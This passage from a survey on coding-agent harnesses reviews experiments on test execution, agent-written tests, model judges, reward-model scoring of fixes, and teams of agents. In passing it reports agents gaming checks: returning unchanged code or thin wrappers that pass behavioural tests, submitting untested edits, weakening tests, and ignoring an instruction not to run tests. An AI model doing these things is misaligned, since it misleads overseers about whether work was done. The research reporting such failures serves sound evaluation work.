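The harness can stop sooner if the agent is stuck. An ordinary program can detect when a nearly identical edit produces the same error, and a model judge can decide less obvious cases. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) combines the two. When a rule flags a possible loop, a judge reads a summary of the agent's last 24 actions and compares the run's length with the usual length for that repository. The judge is instructed to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

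The harness should also save every version and keep the best, which may not be the latest. In the messaging application, this would have preserved the version that scored 80.9. With a test suite, a cautious rule is to replace the saved version only if the new one passes more tests and breaks none that passed before. The gate should still reject the best version if it fails a required check, but that version is a better starting point for the next repair or for an engineer.

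Model judges need a wider margin because their verdicts vary. Wu and colleagues asked a judge for eight votes on each version and replaced the saved one only if the new version received at least five more approvals. With a judge that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, this rule kept accuracy at 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without any repair. Five unconditional repairs reduced it to 5.7%. In the favourable setting, however, the rule held accuracy to 81.0% instead of 87.5%.

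If the agent is stuck and the budget allows another attempt, the harness can restart it from an earlier point. Every five steps, Deng and colleagues' system checks the last 15 for a loop. If it finds one, it restores both the code and the conversation to the same earlier step. Resetting only the code would leave the failed reasoning in the prompt, and resetting only the conversation would leave the agent with faulty code and no record of the failure. The full system improved repair accuracy by 10.0% over existing agents, but it also divided the work into stages, so the gain can't be credited to the restarts alone.

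If a restarted agent fails the same check again, the check or the request may be wrong, as with the web shop's outdated €60 test. The harness should then give an engineer the best version, the failing check and a record of what the agent tried.

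## Experiments and traces on letting agents run code

Experiments on repair rounds are about what should happen after a test fails. In a real repository, the agent can also run code whenever it chooses, to reproduce a bug, try out an idea or check an edit. Each run takes time and adds output to the prompt, and the team has to maintain an environment where the project works. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a capable agent does when it can only read and edit files.

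### How often agents run tests

In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted the test runs in 7,745 public traces (records of what an agent did during a task) from four agents using twelve models on SWE-bench issues. The agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. GPT-5.2 averaged only 2.0 in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 18.7 in OpenHands. The average also differed between harnesses for the same model, with Claude Opus 4.5 running tests 10.5 times per task in mini-SWE-agent and 15.9 times in LiveSWEAgent.

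Most of the newer models ran the largest share of their tests in the last third of the task. Later tests also passed more often. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands, the pass rate rose from 42% in the first third to 72% in the last. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents understand the problem better as they work. But a test that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix and pass after it, so the pass rate would rise even if the agent could have written the same fix without running anything.

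Newer agents still differ widely in how they work. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) compared 60 pairs of agents. In each pair, the agents used the same harness and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair still differed clearly on at least two of six measures, which included the number of test runs and the total number of actions. Comparisons between two halves of the same agent's runs showed differences that large only 6.4% of the time, so chance can't explain the result.

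Traces can't show whether testing causes success, because agents may test more when they are stuck. Finding out requires an experiment that changes what the agent can run.

### The same bugs with and without execution

Lin and colleagues ran this experiment on 200 issues, half from SWE-bench Lite and half from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 issues people had screened for quality. They used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the much weaker Qwen2.5-Coder 32B. Each agent attempted every issue under five levels of access to code execution, for a total of 3,000 attempts.

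At the strictest level, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the project's dependencies were missing. Two other levels allowed one and three test runs, respectively. Another allowed any number but asked the agent to consider the cost, and the last set no restriction. The official SWE-bench tests then scored every patch. The table shows the number of issues solved out of 100.

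| Agent and issues | No execution | Budget of one | Budget of three | Asked to consider cost | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

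The two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, solved a combined 274 of 400 issues without execution and 279 with unlimited execution, a gap of 1.25 percentage points. They solved 21 issues only with execution and 16 only without it. None of the differences between no execution and unlimited execution was statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that execution made no difference. Lin and colleagues tested whether each gap was reliably smaller than five points, and only one of the six comparisons, Codex on the Verified issues, passed. A rough calculation from the combined counts, treating the 400 pairs as independent, gives a 95% range from about 2 points in favour of no execution to about 4 points in favour of unlimited execution. A large benefit on these issues is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

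The savings depended on the agent. Without execution, Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and took about half as long. Codex used 13% fewer tokens on the Lite issues and only 1% fewer on the Verified ones, because it ran fewer tests in the first place and used far more tokens on everything else.

Claude Code did not fully follow the instruction. It tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and about half of those attempts returned a usable pass or fail. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified issues with the harness blocking Claude Code's test commands. Claude Code solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when execution was unlimited. The gap is compatible with no effect, but it is the largest among the commercial agents' main comparisons.

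The budgets limited test runs even less, since only the prompt enforced them. With a budget of one run, OpenCode tried to run tests 12.9 times per Lite issue, compared with 10.7 times with no limit. Its better score under that budget therefore can't support Lin and colleagues' proposal that a single well-chosen test run helps. The prompt's wording may have mattered more, because OpenCode submitted a patch for 74 of the 100 issues with the budget and only 50 without it.

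### Why execution changed so few results

One reason is that the commercial agents rarely needed execution to find the fault. On the issues they solved both with and without execution, they edited a correct file more than 95% of the time in either case. Claude Code often ran code before its first edit, but only 80 of 164 such runs on these issues produced a useful clue, such as an error trace pointing to a file. Most of the others failed because of environment problems or printed nothing informative.

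The commercial agents also made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their attempts, depending on the agent and whether it could run code. When that edit is correct, running a test can only confirm it.

The agents' own tests often missed wrong fixes. In failed cases where the agent ran tests after editing, at least one run passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and all of Codex's. These percentages probably overstate the problem, since one passing run doesn't mean that the agent's final tests passed. The Claude Code group also contains 84 issues, although Lin and colleagues' main count lists only 58 that failed both with and without execution.

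When agents pass the wrong tests, the problem is the tests they chose. The experiment measures only what agents gained from running code as they did in 2025, and they might have gained more with better tests.

Lin and colleagues found no sign that execution helped more on complicated bugs. On the 13 Verified issues whose official fix changed four or more separate blocks of code, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it. They conclude that this refutes the idea that harder bugs benefit more from execution, but a difference of three issues is too small to support a conclusion either way.

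### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent that can run code may still write no tests. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined how often six models created a test file when using mini-SWE-agent to attempt the 500 Verified issues.

| Model | Attempts with a new test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
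| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and still came within three points of the best model. Across the models, agents ran their own tests more often on issues they failed to solve (6.5 times) than on those they solved (4.8 times), as one would expect if they test more when stuck.

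Much of the agents' test code printed values without checking them. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements per issue and only 5 assertions, which compare a value with an expected one and fail if they differ. Printed values can help an agent understand the program, but the agent has to judge whether they are right, so a harness can't use a test that only prints values as a deterministic check.

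Chen and colleagues then changed the prompts for four of the models, asking GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file and Kimi and DeepSeek to write none.

| Model | Request | Issues solved, before and after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
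| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved was significant. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 93% of the issues but solved no more issues overall. It solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, probably because repeated runs vary. These results make it doubtful that a general instruction to write tests helps a model that seldom writes them.

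The two models that stopped writing tests saved far more tokens, but both solved fewer issues. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and Chen and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the prompts are equally effective. The original runs came from public records, and some used a different version of the harness. All the agents could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment measures the value of writing new test files, not of running code.

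### What these bugs leave out

SWE-bench issues are a favourable setting for an agent that can't run code. Each starts with a written description of the problem, and 62 of the 100 Verified issues that Lin and colleagues used required changing only one block of code. The issues also come from Python projects, which have no separate compilation step. In a compiled language, an agent that couldn't run anything would also lose the compiler's error messages.

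The models may also have seen the fixes in training. Lin and colleagues compared the patches that each agent wrote with and without execution and found that at most 24% were identical. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, but a model could still remember roughly where a bug was or how the developers had fixed it. Lin and colleagues also point out that Qwen2.5-Coder's training ended before the release of SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak reassurance because Verified is a selection from SWE-bench, which had been public since 2023.

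By late 2026, the Verified issues also left little room for improvement. *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solves 96.2% of them in mini-SWE-agent. The paper also measures the effect of execution on longer tasks.

### Longer tasks and unfamiliar tools

Jin and colleagues' harness, HERMES, assigns a separate model to each file that a task is likely to affect. After the models edit their files, the harness runs the repository, and a diagnosis step identifies which files need another revision. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed when Jin and colleagues removed the execution feedback.

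| Tasks | With execution feedback | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Migrations of whole repositories | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| Command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Building, monitoring, fixing and testing software in DevOps-Gym | 55.4% | 48.2% |

The loss was 3.2 points on bug fixes and between 7 and 10 points on the other tasks. Scores on migrations, which need coordinated changes to many files, fell by almost a third, though there were only 20 migration tasks. Even the small loss on bug fixes matters, since it doubled the share of unsolved issues from 3.0% to 6.2%. But HERMES depends on execution to decide which files to revise, so an ordinary agent might lose less.

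The drop was larger in work with specialised tools. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 tasks in which they had to write a program that detects a particular kind of security flaw in source code. They had to build it on an existing code analyser, using that analyser's own functions or query language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 39.7% of the tasks when it could see compiler and analyser output, and on 13.3% when it could not. Without the output, the share of its programs that compiled also fell, from 92.7% to 67.3%.

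He and colleagues warn that the two sets of runs took place under somewhat different conditions, so the missing feedback may not explain the whole drop. It still plausibly explains much of it. Removing the reference material and worked guidance on the analysers reduced success further, to 8.3%, which suggests that the model didn't know these tools well. Compiler and analyser output can supply facts about an unfamiliar tool that the model couldn't learn from reading the task.

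Other results on large repositories are harder to interpret because the experiments didn't isolate the effect of running code. *Large-scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives* (2026) reports that a system's average score on 522 tasks fell from 0.51 to 0.40 when it could no longer revise its work after running it. The system then made only one pass, which cut the cost from $2.08 to $1.13 per task, so some of the drop in score may come from having fewer attempts. In *ReCodeAgent* (2026), which translates whole repositories between programming languages, removing the agent that tested the translations caused the largest drop in validated results. But the translating agent then took over the testing, so the drop doesn't show what happens without execution.

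*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents building complete programs, such as a C parser, in MoonBit, a new compiled language that models have rarely seen in training. On the hardest tasks, the agents spent 9% to 20% of their actions building, testing, submitting and investigating failures, or roughly 60 actions per task for GPT-5.3-Codex and 150 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The agents evidently relied heavily on running code, but the study included no comparison without it.

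The evidence supports limiting an agent's test runs on small, well-described bugs when cost matters, at least after a trial on the team's own code. It doesn't support limiting them for migrations, long builds or work with tools the model doesn't know.

### Running code to find faults and running it to accept work

Lin and colleagues stopped the agents from running code but still ran the official tests on every patch. Those tests rejected 26 of the 100 patches that Codex produced for the Lite issues without execution. A harness that didn't test patches before accepting them would have let those 26 through. A team can therefore get the saving that Lin and colleagues attribute to not maintaining a test environment for each project only if it has another way to catch wrong patches. A team that tests patches before accepting them still needs the environment, though the agent may not need to use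 it while it works.

Letting the agent run code does not replace the gate either. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten recent agents to build 73 software features in stages, each extending the agent's own earlier code. The projects used Python, TypeScript, Rust or Go. Agents could run any checks they liked, but a hidden test suite checked each stage and the agents did not see the results.

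Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Some drop was inevitable because features had 3.6 stages on average, and agents could fail at each one. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error, and its own tests seldom covered earlier stages. Agents passed a stage's new tests 22.6% of the time if they had failed the previous stage and 70.2% if they had passed it.

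Some of that difference must arise because certain features are harder throughout. Wang and colleagues also didn't report the hidden results to the agents, so the study can't show how many errors the agents would have repaired. It does show that strong agents that can run code freely can keep building on a fault that an independent test suite has already detected.

The gate also has to check more than whether the code compiles. *ScarfBench* (2026) tested five agents on moving Java business applications between frameworks. Many of the results compiled, but the best agent's work passed the behavioural tests in only 12% of whole-application tasks and 15% of smaller ones. In CheckerBench, every program that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in one harness compiled, yet only 23% passed the full evaluation.

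An agent can pass a full suite of behavioural tests without doing the migration it was asked to do. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), some agents returned the old code unchanged or put a thin wrapper around it. These submissions passed every behavioural test because the program still behaved as before. Rejecting them required checking the implementation.

Finally, the gate has to test the version that the agent submits. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harness that accepted work if the latest run had ended without an error, so the agent could edit its code after that run and submit an untested version. The remedy was to have a separate tester agent run the saved tests and decide whether to submit. In the evaluation by He and colleagues, an ordinary program avoids the problem by freezing the submitted source code, rebuilding it in a clean environment and running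 the checks on the result.

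## Experiments on second agents as judges

Researchers need to know the correct answers to measure how often a model judge is right, so they usually test judges on problems that a program can check and hide the program's answer from the judge. The error rates they find may not hold for questions that a program cannot check, which are the ones a harness needs a judge for. Only human reviewers can confirm the error rates on those questions.

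### Reviews that spoiled right answers

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported that models became less accurate after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback, though many researchers at the time believed such review could help. The models answered a question, criticised their answer and then answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after a second. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one more often than it corrected a mistake.

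Earlier studies reported gains because their harnesses checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the loop once it was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. With this check, the model never revises a right answer, and in a multiple-choice test it can also try other options until one is right.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. In one earlier study of a writing task, the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding the review loop lowered the score to 75.1.

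### Judging, explaining and repairing

A model that reviews an answer has to judge whether it is right, explain what is wrong and use the explanation to write a better one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested these abilities separately in GPT-4, using 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Mystery Blocksworld, it solves the same kind of problem disguised with misleading words.

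The judge was either GPT-4, queried separately, or a program that always gave the right verdict. Each loop could run for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the share of problems solved.

| | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, program as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
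| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Using a program instead of GPT-4 as the judge improved results on all four types of problem. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the criticism mattered much less, since fresh attempts did about as well. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%.

GPT-4's error rate as a judge varied greatly between tasks. It falsely rejected 21% of right answers in the Game of 24 and 15% in Blocksworld, but 96% in graph colouring and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of the right answers and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a colouring was right. Its explanations often cited connections that did not exist in the network.

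Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) turned these findings into a design called LLM-Modulo in *Position*, which argues that language models can't plan but can help with planning. A model proposes a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Only programs judge correctness, such as whether each action is possible or whether a trip stays within budget. Models may judge only style, such as whether the plan will make sense to its user. A controller combines the critics' objections into one prompt for the next attempt, and the harness returns a plan only when every correctness critic accepts it.

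With a plan checker called VAL as the critic, this method solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds. It solved only about 10% of Mystery Blocksworld problems, because the model rarely proposed a workable plan. Even in Mystery Blocksworld, every plan the harness returned obeyed the domain's written rules, though such rules can be incomplete.

### How newer models do

Later work disputes the claim that models can't judge their own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, which solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems on the first attempt. Up to ten rounds of self-critique raised this to 85.5%, and taking a majority vote of five critiques in each round raised it to 89.3%. Using a program to check the plans instead gave 91.5%, so self-critique worked almost as well as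 the program on this task.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and 2026. One task, SAT, asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Its solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Other tasks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions.

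| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong made right | Right made wrong | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2 | 10.6 | 9.3 | 35.4 |

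Review no longer usually lowers accuracy, but a small net change can hide many correct answers that became wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 38% of its correct BBEH multiple-choice answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same to 27% of its correct answers on Humanity's Last Exam. On SAT, where a model can check its answer against each condition, none of the five models changed more than 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues compared the review loop with a single attempt, so the gains may partly reflect the extra computation.

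Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may gain less from a review because they have already reviewed their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

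Reviews can still do net harm when models run without extended reasoning. On the materials science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), review made 342 answers worse and improved 233 across five such models. In 70% of the answers made worse, the review had reported a problem that did not exist.

Whether to act on a judge's rejection depends on the quality of the revisions as well as the judge's accuracy. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that the break-even formula for repair rounds also applies to the answers a judge rejects. If revisions repair 40% of wrong answers and damage 10% of right ones, acting on rejections helps overall only if more than one in five rejected answers is wrong. In the paper's experiment on mathematics problems, revisions repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers, so even a perfect judge would have added only about five points.

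### What makes a second agent independent

A second agent can differ from the first in its context, instructions, model and tools. Researchers have measured some of these differences much more thoroughly than others.

A fresh context removes the reasoning that led to a mistake, but the same model may make the mistake again. GPT-4 rejected almost every correct colouring even though each judgement was a separate query. Lu and colleagues gave their judges only the problem and the proposed answer, and models still gained least from judging their own work. These results show that a fresh context isn't enough, but they don't show how much it helps, because neither experiment included judges that kept the old context.

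The judge's instructions can matter a great deal. In experiments on Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the judge's prompt one after another. The full prompt contained the domain's rules and instructions to look up each action's conditions, check that they held and write down the resulting state.

| Instructions to the judge | Problems solved after ten rounds |
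|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and three-step check | 79.5% |
| Three-step check without the rules | 74.4% |
| "Verify each action" | 64.0% |
| General request to verify the plan | 57.5% |

The first attempt solved about 56% in every case, so a general request added almost nothing. The full prompt made the model itself carry out the procedure that a plan checker follows. Such instructions are easiest to write when the procedure is already known, and then a program can often carry it out instead.

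For faults without such a procedure, better instructions can help a judge find a particular kind of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) had models look for missing premises in chains of reasoning. They caught 31% with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt listing types of error, wrongly flagging 20% of sound chains both times. With a prompt devoted to missing premises, they caught 90% but also flagged half the sound chains. Approval therefore multiplies the odds that no premise is missing by about 1.2 with the general prompt, 3.8 with the list and 5 with the dedicated prompt. The dedicated prompt makes approval slightly more informative than the list does, but a harness that used it as a gate would send half its good work back for repair. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts.

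The best evidence on using a different model as the judge comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how much more accurate a model's answers were when counting only those the judge accepted. The gain was largest when the judge came from another family of models, smaller when it came from the same family and smallest when a model judged itself. Models that solved more problems correctly were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own reasoning.

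Simpler causes may explain part of the pattern. A strong model has little room to improve when it judges its own answers, whereas the models it judges from other families include weak ones with more room. A judge that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, but only from 90% to 97%. A strong model's mistakes are also subtler, which makes them harder for any judge to catch. However, Lu and colleagues found that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, which supports their explanation. The largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in the strongest current models is uncertain.

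Tools let a judge find facts that are missing from the work it is judging. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent write criteria for choosing the best of 16 attempts to fix a software issue. In one criterion, the agent could name the class and the file when it had access to the repository, but could only refer to the file "that contains HTML generation logic" when it didn't. Removing access lowered the share of issues solved by 4.0 percentage points for one coding model and 1.4 for another, though the smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

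### Why similar judges add little

A second judge's approval is useful to the extent that the judge catches errors the first one missed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, cites a model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a set of mathematics problems. Its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5. The next table applies these rates to an agent that is right 70% of the time.

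| Approvals | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One judge | 85% |
| Two judges with independent errors | 94% |
| Two judges with similar errors | 87% |
| The same verdict counted twice | 85% |

In the row for similar errors, the second judge approves 80% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right answers that the first judge approved. These two figures are invented, but the calculation applies to any pair. The value of two approvals depends on how the second judge does on work that the first has already approved, so a team can't calculate it from each judge's separate error rate. The team needs a sample of work with known answers that both have judged. The overlap in judges' errors can be large, as it was among Iyengar's eight judges.

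Letting copies of one model discuss an answer does not remove the overlap in their errors. Huang and colleagues ran a debate between three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. After two rounds, which took nine responses, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Errors in the separate answers also overlap, but the model writes each answer without seeing the others.

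### Scoring fixes without running them

In software, a second agent is most useful as a fallback judge when a project's tests are missing or impractical to run. A general model can judge a proposed fix, but a model trained to judge can do it better. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that small models trained to check their own solutions became much more accurate at judging solutions, including those of another model.

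In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer for coding agents. It reads the full record of an attempt and predicts the word "yes" or "no" for whether the issue is solved. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The scorer judges attempts without running tests, but its developers ran many tests to label the training attempts right or wrong.

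On SWE-bench Verified, Shum and colleagues had an agent make 32 attempts at each issue and kept the one the scorer rated highest. This raised the share of issues solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. The scorer needed the whole record of an attempt, so when it could read only 32,000 tokens, it could score only 12.5% of the attempts.

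Deciding whether to accept a single attempt is a different task from choosing the best of 32. It requires scores that separate right attempts from wrong ones and that match the probability that an attempt is right. AUC measures the separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a scorer that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect scorer has an AUC of 1. Calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the share of attempts that are right. The table shows both measures for two scorers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash.

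| | AUC | Calibration error | Issues solved, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |
| SWE-Gym's earlier scorer | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |

The two scorers have almost the same AUC, but using the older one to choose a fix worked no better than making a single attempt. One possible reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated AUC across all issues at once. A scorer can do well on that measure by recognising easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue.

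Because SWE-RM's calibration error is low, a team using its scores to accept or reject work can set a threshold and roughly estimate how much of the accepted work will be right. But its AUC of 0.783 means that a wrong attempt outscores a right one more than a fifth of the time, so a strict threshold would reject many good fixes. The calibration figure comes from public issues similar to those in the training data, so a team would have to measure it again on its own code.

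Agentic Rubrics, a method from Raghavendra and colleagues, needs no special training. An agent explores the repository and writes a list of criteria, each weighted from one to three. They cover whether the edits are limited to what the fix needs, whether the change meets the request, whether it avoids tricks such as weakening tests, and whether the code should run correctly. A model judge then marks each criterion as met or unmet for every attempt, and an attempt's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The judge sees the request, the criteria and the final patch, but not the agent's reasoning.

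Raghavendra and colleagues selected the best of 16 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria, and GPT-5 graded the attempts against them.

| How the harness chose a fix | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Model judge without criteria | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Agentic Rubrics | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Official tests (best possible) | 51.4% | 65.6% |

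The criteria captured more than half of the possible gain for both models. For Qwen3-32B's attempts, the scores had an AUC of 0.886. That figure isn't directly comparable with SWE-RM's because the attempts came from different agents. Precision, the share of selected attempts that are right, averaged 0.722 across possible thresholds, while random scores would have given about 0.23. The paper's main results don't include a measure of calibration error, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

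The agent that wrote the criteria mattered more than the judge that applied them. With Qwen3-Coder's attempts, about 54% of issues were solved using criteria from the strongest models, compared with 43% using criteria from Qwen3-32B. Changing the judge from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort raised the result only from 52.6% to 55.0%. Clear criteria also made grading stable. When GPT-5 applied 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, its verdict varied on only two.

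The criteria would sometimes be too strict if a fix had to meet them all to be accepted. The developers' own fixes, which passed every official test, averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's criteria. Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-5 review fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It rated 54% of the failed criteria useful, often because the fix missed the root cause or an unusual input, and the other 46% unhelpful, for example because they required one particular solution. A team that acted on every objection would have the same problem Spotify had with its judge. Using the scores to choose between attempts avoids much of this, since a criterion that every attempt fails doesn't change their ranking.

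### When every agent checks only its own part

Even with more reviewers, the most important check can go undone if each one looks at only part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one manager divided a program among eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model, but each had its own context.

In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on this data, so the agents had to choose between the two goals. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, programs built by a team of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those built by a single agent.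 The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models.

Srinivasan and colleagues then required a reviewer to approve each coder's part. They tried dedicated reviewers, other coders and the manager in this role. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to test the effect on the whole system and its safety. This is further evidence that a copy of the same model isn't a dependable check, even with a fresh context and a different instruction.

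Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could change any file. In another measure, the manager wrote a document setting out the system's safety requirements before dividing the work. Combining the two measures was the most reliable.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, whether any noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any tried to fix it. The next table shows the difference between the percentage of sepsis cases each arrangement caught and the percentage the ordinary team caught, averaged across models, before and after adjusting for those three behaviours.

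| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that teams did worse largely because nobody tested the whole program or acted on the results. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. The safety lead seems to have restored those checks. The document did not lead to more testing, and probably helped by making each coder more cautious. The adjustment can't prove that these were the causes, partly because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each program had performed.

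In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, teams again scored lower than the single agent, by 3 to 17 points, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The lead and document together brought most models close to the single agent's score, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead brought Opus 4.1's teams above the single agent's score on an ethics rubric.

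The study used only Claude models and tasks in which safety conflicted with another goal, so it doesn't show that a lead would catch more ordinary bugs. It still gives a reason to assign one agent to run the finished program, with permission to fix a fault in anyone's part, instead of relying on approvals of the separate parts.

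## Why deterministic checks usually run first, and when they should not

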